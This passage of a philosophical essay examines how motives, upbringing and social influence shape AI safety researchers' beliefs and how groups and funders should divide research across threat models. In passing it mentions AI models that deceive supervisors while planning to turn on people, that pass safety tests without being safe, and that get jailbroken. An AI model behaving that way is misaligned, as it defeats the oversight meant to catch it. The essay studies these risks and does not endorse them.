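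Money may also shape academic opinion. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a complaint, from the journal issue that contained Ahmed and colleagues' study, that a few industrialists' money, influence and beliefs seem to limit what researchers can say in the main computer science journals. The writers were criticising the whole industry, including its talk of superintelligence. If they are right, the pressure also affects how freely computer scientists can write that their sponsors' products are dangerous.

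Professional pride can bias researchers even without a sponsor's influence. Bengio admitted to looking away from arguments which implied that his life's work might do harm, and a less eminent researcher would find such arguments no easier to face. Academic critics of existential risk have interests too, because many of them study present harms and argue that attention and money should go there instead. They may well be right, but readers should treat their argument as they would a safety researcher's case for more safety funding.

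### Cohen's worry

All this leaves a question for the people inside, on either side, who learn that their conviction has causes of this kind.

In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, more or less on a whim. Philosophers at the time disagreed about whether there is a real distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean ("bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones, which depend on how the world is. Cohen later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed him that he seemed to believe in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

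Cohen built this into an argument that seems to make it irrational to keep any belief we hold only because of our upbringing. Martijn Boot, in an essay also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, replies that the argument is fallacious. It would count against a great many beliefs, since almost everything anyone believes has some accidental cause. But a person can come to a belief by accident and also have good reasons for it.

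The philosopher Roger White doubted that such discoveries are, by themselves, a reason to doubt a belief. In his view, Cohen should be troubled that intelligent, well-informed people at Harvard disagree with him, and the story about graduate schools adds no further reason for doubt. White also suspected that the worry assumes we may keep a belief only when we have separate grounds for trusting the reasoning behind it, a standard that would leave us unable to trust our reasoning about anything.

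Katia Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, agrees that the demand is excessive but thinks there is a real problem beyond disagreement. If a citizen found out that a dictator had brainwashed the whole country, the lack of dissent would not reassure them. She also imagines an experiment in which participants read data on whether pets help sick elderly people, then learn that a video had primed half of them, without their noticing, to misread the data. A participant who found the data convincing can't reply, "Pet therapy does work, so luckily I wasn't primed," because that answer relies on the judgement in question.

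The experimenters' message turned the mere possibility that someone had tampered with the participant's judgement into a 50 per cent chance. Vavova builds her principle on this difference. She holds that we should revise a belief to the extent that we have good reason, independent of the belief itself and the arguments for it, to think we are mistaken. Without such a reason, we may keep the belief even if we can't prove that our judgement is reliable. This avoids White's slide into general scepticism.

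By this test, Cohen probably should have lost confidence. He thought the two universities trained philosophers equally well, yet at least one of them was producing graduates with the wrong answer, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. He could have stayed confident in another version that Vavova describes, in which Harvard's leading philosopher was magnetic and Oxford's was dull. Cohen would then have had reason to think that Harvard's students were more likely than Oxford's to have followed their teacher.

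### When a researcher should lose confidence

Suppose two equally able students, Ana and Ben, have read the same papers and consider an AI safety group and a company team that trains larger models equally good places to learn the truth about AI. They toss a coin, and Ana joins the safety group while Ben joins the company team. Three years later, Ana puts the risk at 20 per cent and Ben puts it at 1 per cent. They are in Cohen's situation, and both should lose confidence. Neither can answer that they were lucky to join the group that judged the risk correctly. The principle implies that their estimates should move closer together, but it doesn't determine how far each should move.

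Now suppose Ana spent those years testing whether models deceive their supervisors, which Ben never studied. She then has a reason to trust her position that does not assume her conclusion, but only on the questions her tests address. The tests give her some evidence about whether models misbehave, and almost none about whether governments would respond in time. Ben may have learned more than she did about how often engineers catch such faults before release.

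Selection calls for a different response from influence. Someone who put the risk at 30 per cent before she met anyone in the field did not get her estimate from her colleagues. Selection is no evidence that she reasoned badly, but she should not treat her colleagues' agreement as confirmation, because most people who disagree would not be in the field. If she also learns that four in five equally careful people arrived at lower figures, she has a reason to lower her estimate somewhat. White's account seems right here, since only the disagreement gives her that reason.

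Often a researcher has no such evidence, only an uncomfortable suspicion. For example, she might have learned the argument from her best friend and would hate to fall out with him, but nothing suggests that he misled her. Seyed Mohammad Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases", in which the discovery is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He argues that it can still give her a practical reason to address the worry. The obvious way is to examine the argument again.

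Whether that is enough depends on the kind of claim. If she doubts the theorem about agents keeping their options open, she can check the proof line by line, and her friendships will not change the result. But her estimate of the chance that misaligned AI would permanently disempower humanity is a judgement. If she rereads Carlsmith's report to check it, she will be relying on the same judgement that her friends may have biased, so she might not notice the bias.

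For claims like that, she could ask several people outside the field to read the best arguments on both sides and write down their estimates before seeing hers. She could also write down what she expects AI systems to do over the next two years, and ask someone who disagrees with her to score those predictions. An engineer who is sure that testing will catch any dangerous model before release has the same reason to do both.

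## Should motives decide what gets researched?

A researcher may never know whether the evidence or her friends convinced her about AI risk, but she still has to choose a project. She could work on the danger that drew her into the field or on the one with the strongest arguments for working on it. Her choice matters to other people because money and staff that go to her project are not available for another.

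### From a threat model to a project

A threat model supports a project if the project would make one of the steps in the model less likely. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean asked which research would reduce existential risk the most, and how. The answers show how much people's fears shape their research agendas.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, considered deception the main danger to test for. Behavioural tests could miss a system that cooperates while planning to turn on people later, so he thought it essential to develop mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of a neural network to work out what it is computing. He argued that no other method could completely rule out deception.

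Nora Belrose worried more about extreme inequality, so she favoured open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, to keep elites from controlling the technology. Gillian Hadfield feared that untrustworthy AI would wreck institutions such as banks, so she was running experiments on whether AI agents can learn a society's rules by observing it. She gave the example of old pandemic signs that tell people to wear a mask. People know that the signs no longer state the real rule, except perhaps in a hospital, but an AI that only obeys instructions would not know this.

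None of these projects does much about the other two dangers. A company could understand its model perfectly and still make a few people extremely rich, and an open-source model can deceive whoever downloads it. A project can also make another danger worse. One of McLean's interviewees saw misuse of open-source models as an existential threat. Belrose accepted that open source makes misuse easier, but did not think the risk of terrorism outweighed the benefits. They could agree about everything that happens when a company releases a model and still disagree about whether the company should release it.

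Some research helps with more than one danger. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wanted more work on robustness, which is an AI's ability to keep working properly when someone tries to trick it. Many plans for controlling advanced AI use one system to supervise another, and they fail if the supervisor is easy to fool. Robustness also makes misuse harder, because robust models are more difficult to jailbreak, or talk out of their safety rules. Gleave would still have a reason to do the work if he stopped believing one of these two arguments.

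Funders can misjudge a project when researchers justify it with one threat model but it helps only with another. Suppose a team trains a model to refuse requests for help with pathogens, but its grant application presents the work as a way to prevent AI takeover. The training would make misuse harder, but would do very little about a system that pursues its own goals without a user's request. If the funder thinks takeover is three times as likely as misuse, it may value the project at three times what it is worth. It may also treat a fall in successful jailbreaks as progress against takeover. If someone later refutes the takeover argument, the funder might cancel the project even though it still helps prevent misuse.

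### The likeliest catastrophe and the best project

The case for following the strongest arguments is that motives are partly accidental. A student might choose biosecurity over alignment because they met a biosecurity researcher at university, but that meeting has no bearing on which problem needs more work. If everyone works on whatever first moved them, the field will neglect dangers that are less interesting to hear about.

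But the danger with the strongest argument, or the highest probability, is not always the best one to work on. What matters is how much difference more work would make:

reduction in risk = chance of the catastrophe × share of that chance the extra work removes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that takeover has a 6 per cent chance of happening and misuse a 2 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. An extra team could remove 1 per cent of the takeover risk or 4 per cent of the misuse risk, perhaps because fewer people already work on misuse:

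Takeover: 6% × 1% = 0.06 percentage points

Misuse: 2% × 4% = 0.08 percentage points

The team should work on misuse, although takeover is three times as likely.

Now suppose the team does not care about misuse and would be only half as productive on it. Its work there would remove 0.04 points, so working on takeover becomes the better choice. The team's motives have changed what it can achieve, even though takeover is no more likely than before.

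This is the best argument for taking motives into account, but it has limits. In the example, the team would have to lose more than a quarter of its productivity before work on takeover became the better choice. Researchers who want to keep their current project also have an incentive to overestimate how badly they would do on another. The double or triple weight that Shlegeris gives to projects he enjoys would reverse the order here, but nobody has measured whether enjoyment makes safety researchers that much more productive.

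A funder, unlike the team, can also find different people. A second team might care about misuse and be half as productive on takeover. If each team works on the problem it cares about, together they remove 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14 points. If they swap, they remove 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07. Convictions therefore help a funder choose who should work on a problem, but they are a poor guide to how much work it should get.

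The least certain numbers in such calculations are usually the shares of each risk that extra work would remove. If the extra team could remove 1.5 per cent of the takeover risk instead of 1 per cent, work on takeover would score higher, by 0.09 to 0.08, even for a team that liked both problems equally. Nobody can estimate these shares to within half a percentage point, so a funder who takes the uncertainty seriously would probably support both teams.

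### Why a field may want its members to disagree

There is also a case for letting people follow different convictions even if doing so makes no one more productive. Kitcher (1990) argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that a group of scientists can do worse when each sensibly backs the best-supported idea.

Kitcher opens with the end of the phlogiston theory, according to which burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. He imagines that the evidence favoured this theory by 51 to 49 until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier changed that to 49 to 51. If every chemist were perfectly rational, they would all have switched to Lavoisier's chemistry as soon as they heard. Kitcher thinks that would be a badly run community, because with the evidence so close, someone should have kept working on the phlogiston theory.

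He makes the same point about continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea. Du Toit may have been unreasonable to do so, but his work helped geology.

To show when dividing the work pays, Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and have two methods to choose from. In one version of his model, the chance that a method succeeds with *n* people working on it is:

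*p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*))

Here *p* is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly adding people raises the chance of success. Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both work, which keeps the algebra simple because their chances can be added together.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 20 chemists, *k* is 0.3, and *p* is 60 per cent for X-ray photographs and 30 per cent for building models. Any one chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so chemists who ignore what the others are doing will all choose X-rays, and the group's chance of success will be 60 per cent. If 11 use X-rays and nine build models, the group's chance rises to 86 per cent, because the first few model-builders add much more than the last few people on the X-ray team, who add almost nothing.

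Kitcher then considers chemists who care only about winning a prize, which each member of the successful team is equally likely to get. Some will leave the crowded method for the one with fewer rivals. With these numbers, they end up with 14 on X-rays and six on models, a split at which nobody can gain by switching. Their chance of finding the structure is 84 per cent, far better than that of the high-minded chemists. Kitcher adds that perseverance, loyalty and personal investment in an idea can have a similar effect. A researcher who sticks with an unfashionable threat model because of something she read at 15 may be useful to the field in the same way as du Toit was to geology.

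Under science's priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit, and someone a week behind gets almost none. Strevens (2003) argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that this rule helps spread resources across research programmes in a way that benefits society. It works especially well where later successes add little to the first, as when a second team discovers the same molecule.

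Safety research often does not fit that description. A second safeguard that works in a different way is valuable because the first one might fail. There is also no obvious prize to compete for, because nobody can identify who prevented a catastrophe that never happened. In Kitcher's example, everyone can recognise a correct answer, but an AI that passes a safety test may be safe or may be good at passing tests. So ambition is less likely to spread researchers sensibly in AI safety than in chemistry, and the field has to rely more on differences in conviction or on deliberate planning.

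*Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, an online essay about Kitcher's paper, objects that scientists do not need selfish motives to divide the work. If the evidence favoured one theory over another by 51 to 49, a scientist who cared only about truth would suspend judgement and want someone to explore both. They might also choose a neglected idea because there was more left to discover. This seems right when the evidence is close, though the essay's author concedes that it might be harder when the evidence clearly favours one side. Kitcher thinks that pursuing an idea one considers inferior makes sense only as part of a community with a shared goal.

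A chemist replied to the essay that the division may not matter, because supporters of rival theories often run the same experiments. The author gave the extinction of the dinosaurs as a counterexample, since people who blame volcanoes have to dig in different places from people who blame a meteor. Both situations occur in AI risk research. Robustness research is much the same whether the researcher fears takeover or misuse, but someone who fears inequality would hardly ever run Hubinger's experiments.

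### How much researchers should hear from each other

Disagreement can disappear too early if everyone sees the same results. Zollman (2007) ran computer simulations of scientists who learn from their own experiments and from those of colleagues they are in touch with. In some situations, the group was more likely to reach the right conclusion when its members knew less about each other's results. A run of bad luck can make the better method look worse. If everyone hears about it, they may all drop the method and never collect the data that would have corrected the mistake.

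Research on stomach ulcers is the usual real-life example given of too much communication among researchers delaying a discovery. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that does not show the relevant bacterium well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that bacteria do cause most ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize for it. Historians and philosophers still dispute whether too much communication caused the delay.

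Zollman also found that the more reliable groups took longer to reach the right answer. If AI is improving quickly, a field that needs thirty years to settle which threat model is right may settle it too late. In models of this kind, very stubborn researchers who communicate poorly can fail to ever agree. Researchers in a field need to disagree for long enough to test the alternatives, and then reach agreement.

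Other simulations suggest gentler ways to keep researchers pursuing different approaches than hiding results. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that mavericks, who avoid approaches others have already tried, make the followers around them more productive, so a mixture of the two is often ideal. In *Better than Best*, groups whose members switched to any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available. All these models are very simple, and their designers chose how quickly ideas produce results. They show that a division of labour can help, but a funder cannot use them to decide whether to put 10 or 40 per cent of its money into unpopular ideas.

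### When convictions share a source

Letting researchers follow their convictions spreads work across different problems only if their convictions differ, and those convictions may not differ much if everyone got them from the same sources.

If 100 researchers choose independently, each with a 70 per cent chance of working on takeover and a 30 per cent chance of working on misuse, about 30 will work on misuse, and almost certainly at least one will. If all 100 instead copy one admired teacher, who chose with the same odds, there is a 70 per cent chance that nobody works on misuse and a 30 per cent chance that nobody works on takeover. Each researcher feels just as strongly in both cases, but in the second, one person's choice determines what the whole field works on.

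Four of the people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* complained that many in the field do not think enough for themselves, and that some are too ready to adopt the views of a few leaders such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. Jamie Bernardi found this more worrying now that the field has a major voice in AI policy. A funder can also encourage this conformity if applicants learn which threat model it prefers and describe their work to match.

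The 2020 survey of safety researchers showed that the field is more varied than the 100 copiers. But people can disagree about scenarios and still share an assumption that none of them tests. For example, nearly everyone in a field that selects for worry will assume that catastrophe is likely enough to be worth planning for. Someone who expects AI to remain a normal technology might study how hospitals and courts can adopt it without serious accidents, but that work may go undone if the topics are chosen by people who expect something far stranger. Kitcher's argument is therefore a reason to recruit from several sources, but it does little to justify letting people from a single source all follow their own convictions.

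### How well experts agree about priorities

Experts seem to agree on broad areas of research but not on which projects are best, so the field can't simply follow their advice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups its priorities under assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and keeping control of them, with topics ranging from loss of control to effects on society. But it is easier to agree on a list than on what to leave out, and this one is broad enough to include almost everyone's favourite project.

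McLean's interviewees were more divided about the most promising direction. Mechanistic interpretability got the most votes, with six, but two people spoke against it. Four chose black-box evaluations, which test what a model does without looking inside it, and another four chose governance work. Ajeya Cotra thought black-box tests could provide up to 85 per cent of what was needed. She thought interpretability might provide all of it, but that it had made no progress and might not make any in time. Hubinger thought a deceptive model would hide in exactly the part that black-box tests missed. Both wanted to catch dangerous models before release, but their shared threat model did not lead them to the same agenda. The interviews ended in early 2024, and both methods have developed a great deal since.

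Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ran a more systematic test. *TASTE* examines whether AI models can judge safety research proposals, and the human judgements they collected for comparison were surprisingly inconsistent. They had an AI model write 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions, and recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. For each question, four of the researchers scored the proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

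Working alone, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Discussion did not help overall, as people in different pairs agreed 49 per cent of the time afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for judgements that a researcher still felt strongly confident about after the discussion, where it reached 68 per cent. These made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

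Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. For the resulting 92 pairs, they estimate that another researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time. On the 50 pairs where the same second researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent. The best AI model reached 60 per cent. Experts can therefore often tell a good proposal from a clearly worse one, but Baig and colleagues chose these pairs because the answer seemed clear, which would have excluded most decisions that a funder finds difficult.

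There are reasons to be cautious about the low figures. A commenter on *TASTE* worked out that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Some researchers also judged proposals outside their speciality. Because an AI wrote all the proposals to similar standards, they may have differed less in quality than real applications do.

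Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort the disagreements in the discussion transcripts by apparent cause. They attributed 23 per cent to different expectations, such as how well a technique would work or how future AI would behave. Another 21 per cent came from weighing importance, novelty and the chance of progress differently. More than a third came from problems such as misreading the proposal, finding it confusing or not knowing about earlier work. Researchers could fix many of these problems by reading more carefully, whatever their reasons for entering the field.

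The AI based its questions on human proposals that all came from empirical safety research, in areas such as controlling untrusted models and supervising systems more capable than people. The ten researchers were therefore comparing projects in neighbouring areas, not choosing between work on takeover, war and inequality. If specialists agree this little about these projects, they will probably find it even harder to compare a laboratory experiment on deception with a study of how dictators might use AI.

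### Rules for a researcher, a group and a funder

A researcher choosing a project could start with the two or three threat models she finds most credible, whether or not they are why she joined the field. She would write down how each possible project makes a step in one of those threat models less likely, and drop any project for which she can't. She could then choose the project she would do best, counting her enthusiasm because it helps predict how much effort she will put in. Her motives would not affect her judgement of which dangers are real.

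A few of the people McLean approached would object to this exercise because they thought the field already spends too much time on theories of impact, or accounts of how work will lead to a better outcome. Richard Ngo said he could make up such accounts but mostly tried not to. He considered it "almost axiomatic that understanding things helps", in ways nobody can predict, and pointed out that scientists constantly make discoveries by accident while their plans fail. A researcher who has to invent an account of how her experiment will help humanity survive may choose whichever experiment is easiest to explain.

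Ngo's objection is strong for basic science, but it doesn't help much in choosing which of two things to try to understand. Some knowledge also makes AI more powerful without making it safer. Cotra compared AI developers to people driving through fog towards gold, with spikes all around and a cliff at the end. Clearing the fog lets them drive faster, but she would still clear it, because otherwise they will hit the spikes or go over the cliff. That reasoning is a short theory of impact, and a short one may be enough for most projects, as long as the researcher reviews it once a year and whenever she learns something that undermines it. Without those reviews, she could miss a change in which work is most useful. Hubinger, for example, defended MIRI's early theoretical work by saying that there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time, but he thought that by the time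 of his interview the best work was all empirical.

It makes sense for a research group to agree on the threat model behind each project, but members need not all find the threat equally frightening. People with different motives can work on the same robustness experiment if they agree on what would count as success. The group could also ask someone who is more concerned about a different threat to look for ways the project might make that threat worse, as Belrose's critics do with open-source AI.

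Groups should be more careful about trying to cover everything. In another version of Kitcher's model, a method makes slow progress until enough people join. If it takes ten people to realise a method's full potential, one person achieves only about 3 per cent of it, while five achieve half. A lone researcher who leaves the main project for a neglected one may therefore accomplish almost nothing, even if the neglected project should have more people. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move several people at once. For AI safety, this suggests that a small group should concentrate on one or two agendas, with variety coming from differences between groups. However, the director could move everyone in the wrong direction, and junior staff who depend on the director for a reference may not say so.

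Funders can do most to shape the overall division of labour, because they see many applications at once. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science, and not only an invisible hand, affect how well scientists divide up the work. A funder might first divide its budget roughly among threat models according to how much difference more money would make, and then choose the teams most likely to do good work on each. Because the researchers in *TASTE* seldom agreed, it should treat small differences in reviewers' scores as noise and, where it can, fund several close candidates instead of searching for the single best.

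One reasonable objection is that the rough division would depend on numbers as shaky as the 1 and 4 per cent in the example above. A funder could reduce this problem by asking several people with different backgrounds to estimate the numbers separately, and by changing its budget only when most of the estimates point the same way. It would still make mistakes, but so would a funder that relied on instinct instead of numbers, and the second funder's mistakes would be harder to find.

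Funders can also leave room for ideas they did not think of. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, lists the questions it wants to support this year in its research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), but welcomes proposals that match none of them exactly if they clearly serve the same scientific aims. This lets in unexpected methods more easily than unexpected threat models, because the funder has still chosen the aims. Someone who thinks the aims are wrong needs a different funder, or a small fund whose reviewers do not share the main funder's convictions. Much of the work such a fund supported would probably fail, and the fund would add little variety if its reviewers came from the same university groups and had read the same books as everyone else.
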